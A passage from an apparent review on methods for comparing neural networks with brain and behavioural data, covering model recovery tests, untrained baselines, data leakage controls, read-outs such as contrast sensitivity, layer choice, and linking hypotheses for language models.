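With ridge regression, the correct architecture had the highest median score for most layers. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, another architecture scored higher. For example, CORnet-S was the best match for some layers of ResNet-18. A researcher who took that result at face value would conclude that the target had recurrent connections, although ResNet-18 has none. This mistake matters because some researchers have used predictivity to argue that the visual cortex relies on recurrence.

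Han and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that also needs no fitted weights. The right architecture scored highest for every target they tested, although some wrong candidates came close. When they used all the target's units instead of 3,000, the right architecture scored clearly higher than the others, which suggests that recording more neurons would help.

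They then removed the exact architecture from the candidates and asked only whether the target was convolutional or a transformer. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with each layer of three targets. Regression scores did not differ significantly between the two families for 3 of the 12 layers of VGG13, 6 of the 18 layers of ResNet-34 and 1 of the 24 layers of a large transformer. Scores varied so much within each family that the answer could depend on which networks a researcher included.

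The choice of images also affected how well the right architecture could be identified. Han and colleagues measured identifiability with an index, which is the score of the right architecture minus the average score of the others, divided by the sum of the two. If the right one scores 0.80 and the others average 0.72, the index is 0.08 / 1.52, or about 0.05. Even in early layers, the index was higher for ImageNet photographs, photographs from the web and pictures of synthetic objects than for textures and noise, which Brain-Score used for V1 and V2. However, the texture set had only 135 images and the other sets had at least 3,000 each, so the number of images may account for part of the difference.

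### Twenty networks and 4.5 million judgements

Real data are noisy, and noise makes it harder to tell models apart. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, therefore ran a model recovery test with realistic noise, using the odd-one-out task that Muttenthaler and colleagues had studied. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the activations X of 20 vision networks for 1,854 photographs, from the last layer before any classification. For each network, fit a matrix W with p rows and p columns, where p is the number of units, so that the transformed activations XW best predict 4.5 million human choices.
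2. Adjust the randomness of each fitted network's choices until it matches that of people.
3. Choose one network as the generator and let it make synthetic choices about new sets of three photographs.
4. Fit all 20 networks to these choices from scratch, including the generator, which no longer has the W from step 1.
5. Test each network on photographs that it was not fitted on, and count the recovery as successful if the generator predicts best.

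The similarity S_bc between photographs b and c is the sum of the products of their transformed activations. The probability that a network picks a as the odd one out of a, b and c is

p(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

T is a temperature that sets how random the choices are. Suppose S_bc is 2, S_ab is 1 and S_ac is 0. At T = 1 the network picks a with probability 0.67, c with 0.24 and b with 0.09. At T = 2 these become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Avitan and Golan set T separately for each network so that its most likely choice had an average probability of 0.678. This is the human noise ceiling for the task, measured by having about 30 people judge the same 1,000 sets.

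They repeated the simulation 30 times with each of the 20 candidate networks as the generator, which made 600 simulations for every amount of data. Guessing would find the generator 5 per cent of the time. With a few thousand synthetic choices for fitting, the right network won in fewer than 20 per cent of simulations. With 100,000, more than most behavioural experiments collect, it won in fewer than half. Even with 4.2 million, it won in fewer than 80 per cent, and the success rate had levelled off.

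The comparison did not reliably identify even the generator's type of training or architecture. After Avitan and Golan added ten networks, most of them trained to match images with text, there were three types of training, and the winner shared the generator's type in 73.7 per cent of simulations. It shared the generator's type of architecture, convolutional or transformer, in 70.3 per cent.

### Why the wrong network wins

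One possible cause of the poor recovery was the number of fitted weights. W has about one million entries for a network with 1,024 units in its last layer, and nearly 17 million for VGG19, which has 4,096 units. Avitan and Golan therefore reduced every network to 500 principal components, which gave each W 250,000 entries, but recovery did not improve.

The errors were systematic, and the most frequent wrong winner was CLIP ResNet-50, a network that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. It also scored highest on the real human data after the full fit, at 59.6 per cent. That first place is weaker evidence than it looks, because CLIP ResNet-50 can also come first when another network produced the choices.

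Avitan and Golan looked for causes in how far W changed each network's geometry, meaning the distances between its representations of the photographs. They measured this shift as one minus a correlation between the distances before and after the transformation. It was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2, one of the networks that the test often failed to recover. A regression over all pairs of networks then related the generator's lead over each rival to their properties:

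- The lead was larger when the rival had a large shift of its own (standardised coefficient 0.495).
- It was smaller when the generator had a large shift, though this effect was about half as strong.
- It was also smaller when the generator's transformed activations had a high effective dimensionality (−0.455).

Effective dimensionality estimates how many directions a layer really uses. If v_1 to v_N are the variances along a layer's principal components, it is

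(v_1 + … + v_N)² / (v_1² + … + v_N²)

Four components with equal variances have an effective dimensionality of 4, while four with variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective dimensionality of 1.06. After the fit to human choices, the effective dimensionality was 16 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet-B7, another network that the test often failed to recover.

The network that generated the data can predict them less accurately than a wrong network that needs fewer weights. Suppose the signal and the noise in some responses each have a variance of 1. The right network needs 100 weights and captures all of the signal, while a wrong network needs only 10 weights but misses 5 per cent of it. In ordinary regression, estimating each weight from n observations adds about 1/n to the prediction error. With 1,000 observations, the error beyond the noise is 0.10 for the right network and 0.05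 + 0.01 = 0.06 for the wrong one. The right network predicts better only with more than 1,800 observations.

The penalty on W probably adds to this disadvantage, because it pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which would leave the network's geometry unchanged. If the generator needed a large shift to match people, the fit has to recover that shift from noisy choices, while a rival such as CLIP ResNet-50 starts close to the human arrangement. This would fit the regression results, but those come from only 20 networks and do not establish a cause.

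Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with different limits on W, applying the same limit to the generator and the candidates. As W became more flexible, prediction improved but the networks became harder to tell apart. The table gives the accuracy on the real human choices, averaged here over the 20 networks.

| Form of W | Weights for 1,024 units | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
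| None (zero-shot) | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9%, 53.7% |
| One weight per unit | 1,024 | 49.4% | 39.9%, 55.8% |
| 30 columns | 30,720 | 55.7% | 51.2%, 59.4% |
| Full matrix | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 50.7%, 59.6% |

The full matrix halved the gap between the best and worst networks and changed the ranking. The vision transformer ViT-L/16 was 5.9 points ahead of CLIP ResNet-50 without fitting, but 0.3 points behind with the full matrix. On average the full matrix was no more accurate than the one with 30 columns, so researchers could give up a great deal of flexibility here with almost no loss of accuracy.

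These percentages apply to one behavioural task and one set of networks. Neural recordings provide many continuous measurements for each image instead of a single choice, and Avitan and Golan say their results cannot show how severe the trade-off is for such data. The test is also easier than real research in one respect, because the right model is always among the candidates. A procedure that passes it may still mislead researchers when none of the candidates works like the brain.

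### Untrained networks and simple baselines

A control run through the same mapping can show how much of a score depends on what the network has learned. The most common control is an untrained copy of the network. If it scores as well as the trained one, the score reflects the architecture, the mapping or the data rather than learning.

Trained networks usually match brain responses clearly better than untrained ones. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, the average correlation with macaque IT was 0.355 for trained networks and 0.162 for untrained ones. *Reason to Play* (2026) used language models to predict the fMRI responses of people learning video games, and trained models of the Qwen 3.5 family scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as random copies.

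At V1 the results have been less clear, and Leutenegger has since traced the apparent advantage of untrained networks to a step in data preparation. If researchers leave each voxel's typical response in the data, the distances between images mostly reflect how strongly each image drives V1 overall, which depends on its contrast. Untrained networks happened to share this property more than trained ones.

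He predicted that the advantage would appear in the Natural Scenes Dataset if he left the profile in, and it did. Untrained networks led by 0.116, and they led in all eight people. When he removed the differences in overall response strength, the lead fell to −0.009. With the dataset's standard normalisation, none of his 28 analyses favoured the untrained network.

However, an untrained copy is an easy baseline to beat. Leutenegger's simple luminance and contrast features beat the trained network in his first data set. They also beat every network on the Natural Scenes Dataset, where the networks reached only 10 to 15 per cent of the lower estimate of the noise ceiling.

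Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) reported that untrained language models predicted brain responses surprisingly well, and took this as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same three data sets and found that simple variables, such as a word's position and the rate of words, fully account for the untrained models' scores. An untrained network's score therefore needs its own control before it can count as evidence about architecture.

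### Control tasks

Researchers who study language models met the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising words, so its accuracy on them shows how much it can learn by itself. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In an invented example, a probe that scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of 7 points. A simpler probe that scores 95 and 60 per cent has a selectivity of 35 points, so its result is better evidence about the language model.

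The control works because the same words recur in training and testing. Most vision studies test on new images, where memorising random pairings doesn't help. Shuffling the images in those studies therefore exposes leaks between the training and test data, but not a mapping that turns one network's geometry into another's. Shuffling also shows what score to expect by chance, which need not be zero. In Leutenegger's ridge analysis, predicting the average of the training data gave a correlation of −0.092, because when the held-out responses are high, the average of the remaining ones is slightly low. A score just above zero is therefore better than chance in that analysis.

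Hadidi and colleagues built a control model, OASM, that exposes data leakage in language studies. In one of their data sets, ten people read short passages one sentence at a time. Some earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both. Brain responses drift slowly, and neighbouring sentences evoke similar responses for reasons that have little to do with their content. OASM uses no information about language. It only gives similar vectors to neighbouring sentences and unrelated vectors to sentences from different passages.

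With random assignment, OASM predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three data sets. In the passage data set, it accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, OASM scored zero. GPT2-XL's score fell but remained significantly above zero, so some of its predictivity was real.

The leak also changed which layers of GPT2-XL best predicted the responses to the passages. The early and late layers did best with random assignment, but the intermediate layers did best when whole passages were held out. The two sets of 48 layer scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the words of a sentence. Researchers who chose the best layer using random assignment would have read out the model at the wrong depth, even if they had avoided every other form of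 selection bias.

### Stimuli that separate models

Testing on new kinds of stimuli can reveal that a mapping makes different networks look alike, which shuffling cannot do. Suppose a neuron responds to roundness, and in all the training photographs round objects are red and long ones are green. A network with a unit for roundness and a network with a unit for redness both predict the neuron's responses perfectly. On a photograph of a green ball, the first network predicts a strong response and the second predicts none, as long as the researcher does not refit the mapping's weights on the new images.

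*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* applied this logic to 38 vision models, comparing how well they predicted neural responses to familiar and unfamiliar types of images. Cross-validation usually uses only one type of image, so it cannot show whether a model would predict the same neurons' responses to another type.

Researchers can go further and choose images on which the candidate models disagree, which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte called "controversial stimuli" in 2020. Suppose that two models predict different answers in only 5 per cent of random odd-one-out trials. Suppose also that people's choices follow the first model, so that when the models disagree, a person picks its answer 68 per cent of the time and the second model's answer 16 per cent. About 550 random trials would put the first model's lead in correct predictions three standard errors above zero. If the researcher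 shows only trials on which the models disagree, about 19 are enough.

This calculation assumes fixed read-outs. If the researcher refits both mappings to the controversial trials, the models' predictions may become more similar, which would shrink the advantage. Avitan and Golan, who recommend such stimuli, still expect that choosing trials to maximise the disagreement between models would make even flexible comparisons more informative.

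Höfling and colleagues distinguish networks that predict a brain region equally well by comparing how well they predict other regions, which requires no new stimuli. In a made-up example, V4 in one person predicts V1, V4 and a face area in another person with scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. Two network layers both score 0.5 for V4. The first layer scores 0.3 for V1 and 0.4 for the face area, and its three scores correlate with V4's at 0.98. The second layer scores 0.5 for V1 and 0.2 for the face area, and its correlation with V4's scores is only 0.19. The first layer's relationship to the three regions is therefore much more like V4's.

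In the video data, these patterns varied little from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Networks that had tied on a single region differed sharply. Höfling and colleagues mainly used RSA for this analysis because the scores from weighted sums had already reached the level of agreement between people.

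## Reading decisions out of vision networks

Most of the scores discussed so far compare a network with brain recordings. Comparing a network with behaviour needs a separate read-out, because a behavioural experiment ends in an answer and a vision network usually has no output that corresponds to the question. In a typical test of eyesight, a person sees two brief displays and says which one contained a faint striped pattern. A network trained on ImageNet produces 1,000 probabilities, one per label, and no label means "the first display". *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (2025) tested whether AlexNet could detect a path of 12 aligned striped patches in a grid of 256 patches, although AlexNet has no label for such a path either.

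Researchers commonly get a decision variable from a vision network in one of four ways, then apply a rule to it, such as "choose the display with the larger value".

| Read-out | Decision variable | What the researcher fits |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own outputs | The probability of a label or group of labels | Nothing |
| Distance between activations | How far apart two stimuli are in a layer | Nothing, apart from any cut-off |
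| Classifier trained on a layer | A weighted sum of the activations | The weights, using the correct answers |
| Fit to human choices | Similarities between transformed activations | The transformation, using people's answers |

### What each decision variable measures

Even a network's own outputs may need processing. Suppose people say whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. ImageNet has about 120 labels for breeds of dog but only five for domestic cats. If a network gives each dog label a probability of 0.003 and each cat label 0.05, adding the probabilities favours "dog" by 0.36 to 0.25, while averaging them favours "cat" by 0.05 to 0.003. Models that combine vision with language avoid this problem, because a researcher can ask them whether a pattern is visible. Vila-Tomás and colleagues recommend this approach because it resembles the way experimenters question people.

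Distances suit questions about whether two stimuli look different. If a_i and b_i are the activations of unit i for the two stimuli, the general formula is

d = (|a_1 − b_1|^p + |a_2 − b_2|^p + … + |a_N − b_N|^p)^(1/p)

When its exponent p is 2, the Minkowski distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. Vision scientists have long debated which exponent best describes how the visual system pools its signals, and the choice can reverse a result. Suppose one change to an image alters a single unit by 3, and another alters four units by 1 each. The second change is larger with p = 1 (4 against 3) but smaller with p = 2 (2 against 3). A distance also has no direction, so it can show that two displays differ but not which one contains the pattern. To decide that, the researcher has to measure how far each lies from a third image, such as a blank screen.

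A trained classifier does have a direction, given by its list of weights w. It computes w·f_l(x) for each display and picks the display with the larger value. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and fits only w, often separately for each layer. For example, *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy* (2020) describes a network that learned to recognise 1,600 standard colour samples under different lights. The researchers trained a separate linear classifier on each of its five layers, with one output per colour sample. Because the classifier adds no nonlinear step, they took its performance as a sign of how much information about the colours each layer makes available.

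That interpretation depends on keeping the classifier simple, since a powerful enough decoder could perform the task even from the retina. A classifier trained on the correct answers may still make different mistakes from people. Fitting the read-out to human choices, as in the odd-one-out comparisons described earlier, trains it on people's mistakes as well, but makes networks harder to tell apart.

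Any of these decision variables may also need noise. A standard network produces exactly the same activations each time it receives an image, whereas people and animals are inconsistent and sometimes careless. *The importance of contrast features in rat vision* (2023) trained a linear classifier on single layers of AlexNet to sort ten stimuli that rats had also learned to classify. The classifier made no errors on those stimuli and did well on new ones, even when it used fairly early layers. The study then added enough noise to bring its accuracy on the training stimuli down to the rats' level. Its accuracy on new stimuli fell to about 65 per cent at best and almost 50 per cent for some layers, although this was still better than the rats managed. Much of the large advantage that most layers had seemed to have over the rats therefore came from the absence of noise.

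### How Brain-Score reads behaviour

Brain-Score's original behavioural test uses a trained classifier. The human data come from people who saw a picture of an object for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. There were 24 possible objects. A network goes through the test in four steps:

1. The researcher records the activations of a late layer, usually the one before the network's own classification layer, for 2,160 pictures of the 24 objects.
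2. A logistic regression, which turns weighted sums into probabilities, learns to name the object from these activations.
3. For 240 other pictures, it gives a probability for each of the 24 objects. If a picture of a dog gets 0.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "bear", the predicted rate of choosing "dog" over "bear" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.
4. The researcher converts these rates into a measure of how easily each picture can be told from each alternative, subtracts the average for that pair of objects, and correlates the result with the same measure for people.

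The subtraction removes the effect of some categories being harder to tell apart than others, such as dogs and bears compared with dogs and aeroplanes. To score well, a network must have difficulty with the same pictures of dogs as people do. The classifier is never trained on human choices, so the fit could not have directly copied which pictures people find difficult. The training pictures still affect the result, because training on others would change the classifier's weights and might change which pictures are hard for it.

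### Contrast sensitivity

The read-out has a larger effect when the question is whether something is visible at all. A grating is a pattern of alternating stripes, such as light and dark. Its contrast is the size of the difference between the stripes, and its spatial frequency is the number of stripe pairs, or cycles, per degree of the visual field. Experimenters lower the contrast until a person can only just detect the grating. Sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold, so a threshold of 0.005 gives a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against spatial frequency. In people, it is shaped like an upside-down U for gratings that vary in brightness, but for red-green and yellow-blue gratings it is highest at low frequencies and declines from there.

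In *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) measured this function in 240 networks that others had trained for various tasks. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features to decide which of two natural images had the higher contrast. They then tested the classifier on pairs of images in which only one contained a grating, varying the grating's frequency and orientation. The classifier was never trained on gratings, so it could not have learned the shape of the human contrast sensitivity curve from the test stimuli.

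The curves resembled human ones for brightness and for both kinds of colour grating. Their exact shape depended on the training task. Networks trained to remove noise or reproduce their input had the curves closest to human ones, but those trained on edge detection or object recognition also had human-like curves. All the architectures produced such curves, some in early layers and others in intermediate or final ones. Akbarinia and colleagues conclude that contrast sensitivity may depend on neurons at every level of the visual system, although researchers usually attribute it to the early stages.

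The curve describes one layer and its classifier, not the whole network. According to the instructions for the team's code, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the user names the layer at which to cut the network before training the classifier. Finding a human-like curve at some layer is weaker evidence than finding one at a layer the researcher named beforehand. The classifier may also affect the curve's shape. Natural images have most of their contrast at low spatial frequencies, so a classifier trained on them may learn to rely less on units that respond to fine stripes. Running the same procedure on untrained copies of the networks would show how much of the curve comes from this source.

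*Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) measured contrast sensitivity without a classifier. An autoencoder is a network that outputs an image, in this case a restored version of a blurred or noisy input. The researchers fed gratings into the network and divided the output contrast by the input contrast. If a grating with a contrast of 0.10 comes out at 0.06, the sensitivity is 0.6. Vila-Tomás and colleagues group this measure with distance-based measures. The two are closely related because the straight-line distance between a grating and a uniform grey image is proportional to the grating's contrast. But the ratio can be computed only where the network's activations form an image, so it cannot be used to compare hidden layers.

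### Why a classifier and a distance can disagree

Straight-line distance counts every unit equally, while a classifier weights units by how useful they were in its training task. Vila-Tomás and colleagues describe a classifier as applying a different distance metric. The table gives an invented example of a layer with two units, showing how much each unit changes when one of three gratings of equal contrast replaces a blank screen. The classifier was trained on natural images and has a low weight on the second unit because that unit also varies with fine texture.

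| Grating | Change in first unit | Change in second unit | Distance from blank | Classifier with weights 1 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide stripes | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Medium stripes | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Narrow stripes | 0 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

The network is most sensitive to narrow stripes when measured by the distance, unlike people, but its sensitivity peaks at medium stripes when measured by the classifier, as it does in people. Both measures describe the same activations correctly. If the researcher instead trained the classifier on narrow gratings, it would rely mainly on the second unit, and the human-like decline in sensitivity to narrow stripes would disappear.

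The two methods can also differ because one measures a threshold and the other a response at a fixed contrast. They agree if every response grows in proportion to contrast. Suppose the response is 10c at one frequency and 100c² at another, where c is the contrast. At a contrast of 0.05, the responses are 0.50 and 0.25, so the network seems twice as sensitive to the first frequency. If a grating counts as visible when the response reaches 1, both thresholds are 0.10 and the sensitivities are equal. If the response must reach 4, the thresholds are 0.40 and 0.20, and the network is more sensitive to the second frequency. Vila-Tomás and colleagues describe a similar choice for colour, where a researcher can either copy the human procedure by adjusting the energy of two lights until they evoke the same response, or compare the responses to lights of equal energy.

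The type of classifier affects the height of the curve too. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019) compares ResNet-18 with a support vector machine on gratings in the kind of random noise that light produces. A support vector machine is a simpler classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. The paper also reports the performance of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the information in the image.

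The threshold was the contrast at which d′ reached 1.5, where d′ is the distance between the average decision variables with and without the grating, in standard deviations. A person with that d′ who had to choose between two displays would be right about 86 per cent of the time. ResNet-18's sensitivity was on average about 3 per cent below the ideal observer's, while the support vector machine's was about 63 per cent below. Both methods learned from the same kind of images. If either were placed on top of a frozen network, its own efficiency would therefore affect the measured sensitivity, so an absolute comparison with people would mean little without a control.

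### Ten tests of early vision

Vila-Tomás and colleagues chose distances partly to keep the read-out simple. Their test covers ten properties of early human vision. Two are the responses to light of different wavelengths and to changes in brightness and colour. Two more are contrast sensitivity for brightness and for colour, and a fifth concerns the receptive fields of individual units. The other five describe how the response to a pattern grows with its contrast, how that growth depends on spatial frequency, and how the response is weakened by a background that is strong or shares the pattern's frequency or orientation.

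For most of these properties, the decision variable is the straight-line distance between a layer's response to a pattern on a background and its response to the background alone. The researchers tested three networks of similar design:

- BioMultiLayer has four stages modelled on the path from the eye to V1. Its designers took the linear parts from earlier research on vision and set the others using human judgements and data on how backgrounds hide patterns.
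- PerceptNet has a similar structure, but learned its weights by predicting how strongly people notice distortions in images.
- Bio-U-Net starts with the same type of layers as PerceptNet and learned to divide images into labelled regions.

How closely BioMultiLayer's spectral sensitivity (its response to each wavelength of light) resembles that of humans depends on which layer is read out. It is human-like at the first layer, but that match is guaranteed because the layer was designed with one channel for brightness and two for colour. At the fourth and last layer, the channels still respond broadly as they should, but the sensitivity curves have changed shape considerably and the balance between brightness and colour is wrong.

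Brightness shows the opposite pattern. A grey patch looks darker on a bright background than on a dark one, and people notice small differences best when the patch is about as bright as its background. The researchers tested patches with luminances from 0.5 to 120 candelas per square metre on backgrounds from 1 to 160. The first layer's responses fell as the background became brighter, but its response curves, unlike the fourth layer's, lacked a steep section near the background's luminance. No single layer matched people on both properties, and the researchers judged both layers' adaptation to coloured backgrounds to be only partly human-like.

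Vila-Tomás and colleagues respond that different behaviours probably arise at different points in the human visual system too, so reading them from different layers is reasonable. This works for BioMultiLayer because its designers built each stage for a particular job. But a person's judgement about a coloured light passes through the whole visual system, and the distortion at the fourth layer would affect any decision that depended on that layer. A model of the whole chain from stimulus to answer would have to preserve the first layer's sensitivities or provide a separate route for them.

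The researchers measured contrast sensitivity at the last layer, using noise patterns with a fixed contrast of 0.05. The table compares the results.

| Network | Brightness patterns | Colour patterns |
|---|---|---|
| BioMultiLayer | Peak near 4 cycles per degree, as in people | Weaker, and declining at high frequencies, as in people |
| PerceptNet | Peak at middle frequencies, as in people | Also peak at middle frequencies; yellow-blue responses stronger than brightness responses |
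| Bio-U-Net | Strongest at high frequencies | Stronger than brightness responses at middle frequencies |

Bio-U-Net's result contrasts with the finding by Akbarinia and colleagues that human-like curves appear in all architectures. The networks were different, so the disagreement may be real, but the invented example above shows that a change of read-out could also produce it. In a supplement, Vila-Tomás and colleagues therefore recalculated the contrast sensitivity of all three networks with six read-out strategies at every layer. They say the results show that the location and strategy of the read-out both affect the curves, and they offer them as a guide for researchers choosing a read-out.

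They scored the ten properties with two kinds of correlation, both running from −1 to 1. For the roughly 70 per cent of tests that have standard human measurements, they correlated the network's curves with the human ones. They correlated groups of curves together, so a network whose colour responses are too strong relative to its brightness responses scores lower, even if each curve has the right shape. For the other tests, they checked only whether the curves for different backgrounds came in the right order.

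The averages were 0.68 for BioMultiLayer, 0.26 for PerceptNet and 0.20 for Bio-U-Net. BioMultiLayer's lead was statistically significant, but the difference between the other two was not (p = 0.26). The ranking partly reflects how the networks were made, because BioMultiLayer's parameters come from the same kind of human data as the test. The researchers say its good results for wavelengths and receptive fields are unsurprising. They did not build in its contrast sensitivity for gratings in the same way, so its match with human data there is better evidence.

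They also warn that a model can score well and still fail to match human behaviour. PerceptNet's curves for red-green patches on different backgrounds were in the right order and received a good score, but they were almost straight, while the human curves are S-shaped. An average over ten properties also depends on which ten the researchers chose.

A read-out without fitted weights makes it easier to trace a failure to the network. BioMultiLayer's responses to colour changed too abruptly around grey. In the first layer, each unit's response is divided by a combination of the responses around it, and one parameter sets the strength of this division. Changing the parameter in one direction brought the response curves closer to the human ones, and changing it in the other made them worse. Fitting a classifier between the layer and the score might have hidden the difference.

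### Which layer stands for behaviour

Choosing a layer is harder for networks that nobody designed stage by stage. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) compared convolutional networks and vision transformers with people in three experiments, using distances as the read-out in all three.

In the first, people had looked for the odd one out among four-sided shapes, from squares to irregular quadrilaterals. The researchers used the participants' accuracy and speed to estimate how different each pair of 11 shapes looked. For the networks, they averaged the distance between each pair over various sizes and rotations. The best networks' distances correlated with the human ones at close to 0.9, compared with 0.68 for a model that lists geometric properties such as right angles and parallel sides. Two other measures of distance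 gave the same results.

The choice of layer mattered more. For each network, Pajot and colleagues reported the layer that agreed best with people. This was the last layer in 47 per cent of networks, and in the others it lay between the halfway point and the second-to-last layer. Every convolutional network did best at its final layer, but transformers trained to match images with text did best in the middle. Earlier studies had mostly used the last layer, which doesn't affect the convolutional networks' scores but lowers those of these transformers. This could make a difference between read-out locations look like a difference between architectures.

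Choosing the layer with the same human data used to score it also raises the score a little. The 11 shapes make 55 pairs, and a correlation of 0.9 over 55 independent pairs has a standard error of about 0.03. Selection might therefore explain a few hundredths of the score, but not a lead of 0.2 over the geometric model.

In the second experiment, people saw one of 68 shapes and then had to find it among five distractors. This task needed a different decision variable, so the researchers predicted how hard each trial would be by summing the inverse of the distance between the target and each distractor. If the distances are 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, the sum is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. If the nearest distractor moves to a distance of 1, the sum rises to 1.8, and the model predicts a slower choice. The researchers compared these sums with people's choice times after removing the effect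 of how dark each shape was.

For the best network, the last layer's sums correlated with choice times at 0.54. Using the sums from all layers raised the correlation to 0.73, though a regression with many layers also has more freedom to fit the data. Adding the length of the shortest set of drawing instructions for each shape raised it to 0.81, still below the noise ceiling of 0.90. A researcher who read only the best layer would have wrongly concluded that the network lacked information about the shapes that was present in other layers.

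The third experiment tested whether a network places a photograph closest to a simple drawing of the same thing, such as a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle. There were 24 items, so random ordering would put the right drawing in position 12.5 on average. The best network put it in position 2.2 on average. The researchers assume that people, who recognise all the drawings immediately, would always put it first.

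The last layer was best in 58 per cent of networks in the second experiment and 49 per cent in the third. The best layer was the same in the first two experiments for 49 per cent of networks, and in the first and third for only 37 per cent. The layer that best fits one kind of human judgement about shapes is therefore an unreliable guide to which layer will best fit another.

The best layer also depends on whose behaviour it has to match. Schnell and colleagues compared how rats and people recognise objects, using pairs of pictures that favoured either early or late processing in a convolutional network. The late convolutional layers best captured the rats' performance, which also partly followed simple features such as brightness. People's performance was more closely related to the fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones. Researchers who choose a layer separately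 for each species can interpret a difference between the chosen layers as a difference in visual strategy only if they use the same read-out for both species.

Researchers can use neural data to choose the layer without looking at the behaviour. They first match layers to brain areas, as Brain-Score does, and then read the behaviour from the layer assigned to the relevant area. Bonnen and Eldridge (2023) followed this order in *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved with a stimulus-computable model of the ventral visual stream*. They asked whether the perirhinal cortex, a region next to the ventral stream that is important for memory, also contributes to perception. Monkeys without this region had performed normally on visual tasks, which seemed to show that it does not, but people with damage there had trouble with some similar tasks.

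Bonnen and Eldridge first selected the network layer that best fitted recordings from high-level visual cortex, then used a linear read-out from that layer to predict monkeys' choices. The read-out predicted the choices of monkeys with and without a perirhinal cortex. This suggests that the ventral stream alone provides enough information for these tasks, so normal performance without the perirhinal cortex does not show that it plays no part in more demanding tasks.

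This argument is stronger because the neural data fixed the layer before the read-out was tested against the monkeys' choices, so the read-out could have failed. If they had searched all the layers for the one that best predicted those choices, success would have shown only that some stage of the network contains the necessary information. The argument still depends on the match between that layer and the visual cortex, which itself rests on a fitted mapping, and on the assumption that the brain reads these decisions from high-level visual cortex rather than from several areas at once.

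## Reading human measures out of language models

A language model can be read out in more ways than a vision network. Besides the activations in its layers, it gives a probability for every possible next token and can answer questions in writing. Researchers therefore have to choose which of these to compare with human data, and which layer to read.

Researchers must decide how to read out a word that the model has split into several tokens. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, averaged the vectors of a word's tokens. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, used the last token's vector. Tsipidi and colleagues say that other ways of combining tokens might change the results.

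Beyond the input layer, a token's vector depends on everything the model has processed before it, so the amount of preceding text affects the read-out. Marquardt and colleagues gave the model the full text of each recording run, about 600 words. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, used isolated sentences of 9 to 15 words. The same word in the same layer would have different activations in the two studies. More text usually improves a model's predictions, but people have limited memory, so better predictions are not necessarily more human-like.

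### Four linking hypotheses

A linking hypothesis is an assumption about which quantity in a model corresponds to which measurement in people. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) describes four common ones and applies them to a puzzle from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the shape that completes a patterned grid. Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes with digits that stand for properties such as type, size and colour, so that a language model could process the puzzle as text. In a very simple version, the rows might be 1 1 1, 2 2 2 and 3 3 ?.

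| Linking hypothesis | What the researcher reads out for the puzzle | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Whether the activations reflect the relations between the rows | Distances or directions among activations mirror human judgements |
| Surprisal | How improbable the model makes each possible completion | Less probable items are harder for people |
| Prompting | The completion the model picks when it gets the same instructions as people | The written answer is equivalent to a person's answer |
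| Process traces | How much intermediate text the model writes before answering | Longer traces correspond to more effort or longer response times |

Computing similarity requires access to the model's activations, which companies often do not provide. The result also depends on the choice of layer, tokens and distance measure, and that measure may not be psychologically meaningful. Surprisal varies between models and can change substantially with small changes to the input.

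Prompting avoids most of these choices, but the model's answer can depend on the wording and format of the instructions. Models may also write an explanation instead of giving one of the permitted answers.

Process traces are the newest of the four. If a model writes 100 tokens for an easy puzzle and 400 for a hard one, the difference resembles the extra time people take on hard puzzles. But the length may reflect the model's writing style, and its activations may already contain the answer before it starts writing. The written reasons can also leave out what determined the answer.

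Shah and colleagues conclude that a model's alignment with people depends on the assumptions used to link model measures to human ones. For example, a model might choose the same completions as people when prompted, while the length of its reasoning traces is unrelated to their response times. Both results would be correct, so a claim that the model "reasons like people" would have to state which model measure is being compared with which human measure.

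### Surprisal

The surprisal of a word w is the negative logarithm of its probability given the preceding words:

s(w) = −log p(w | preceding words)

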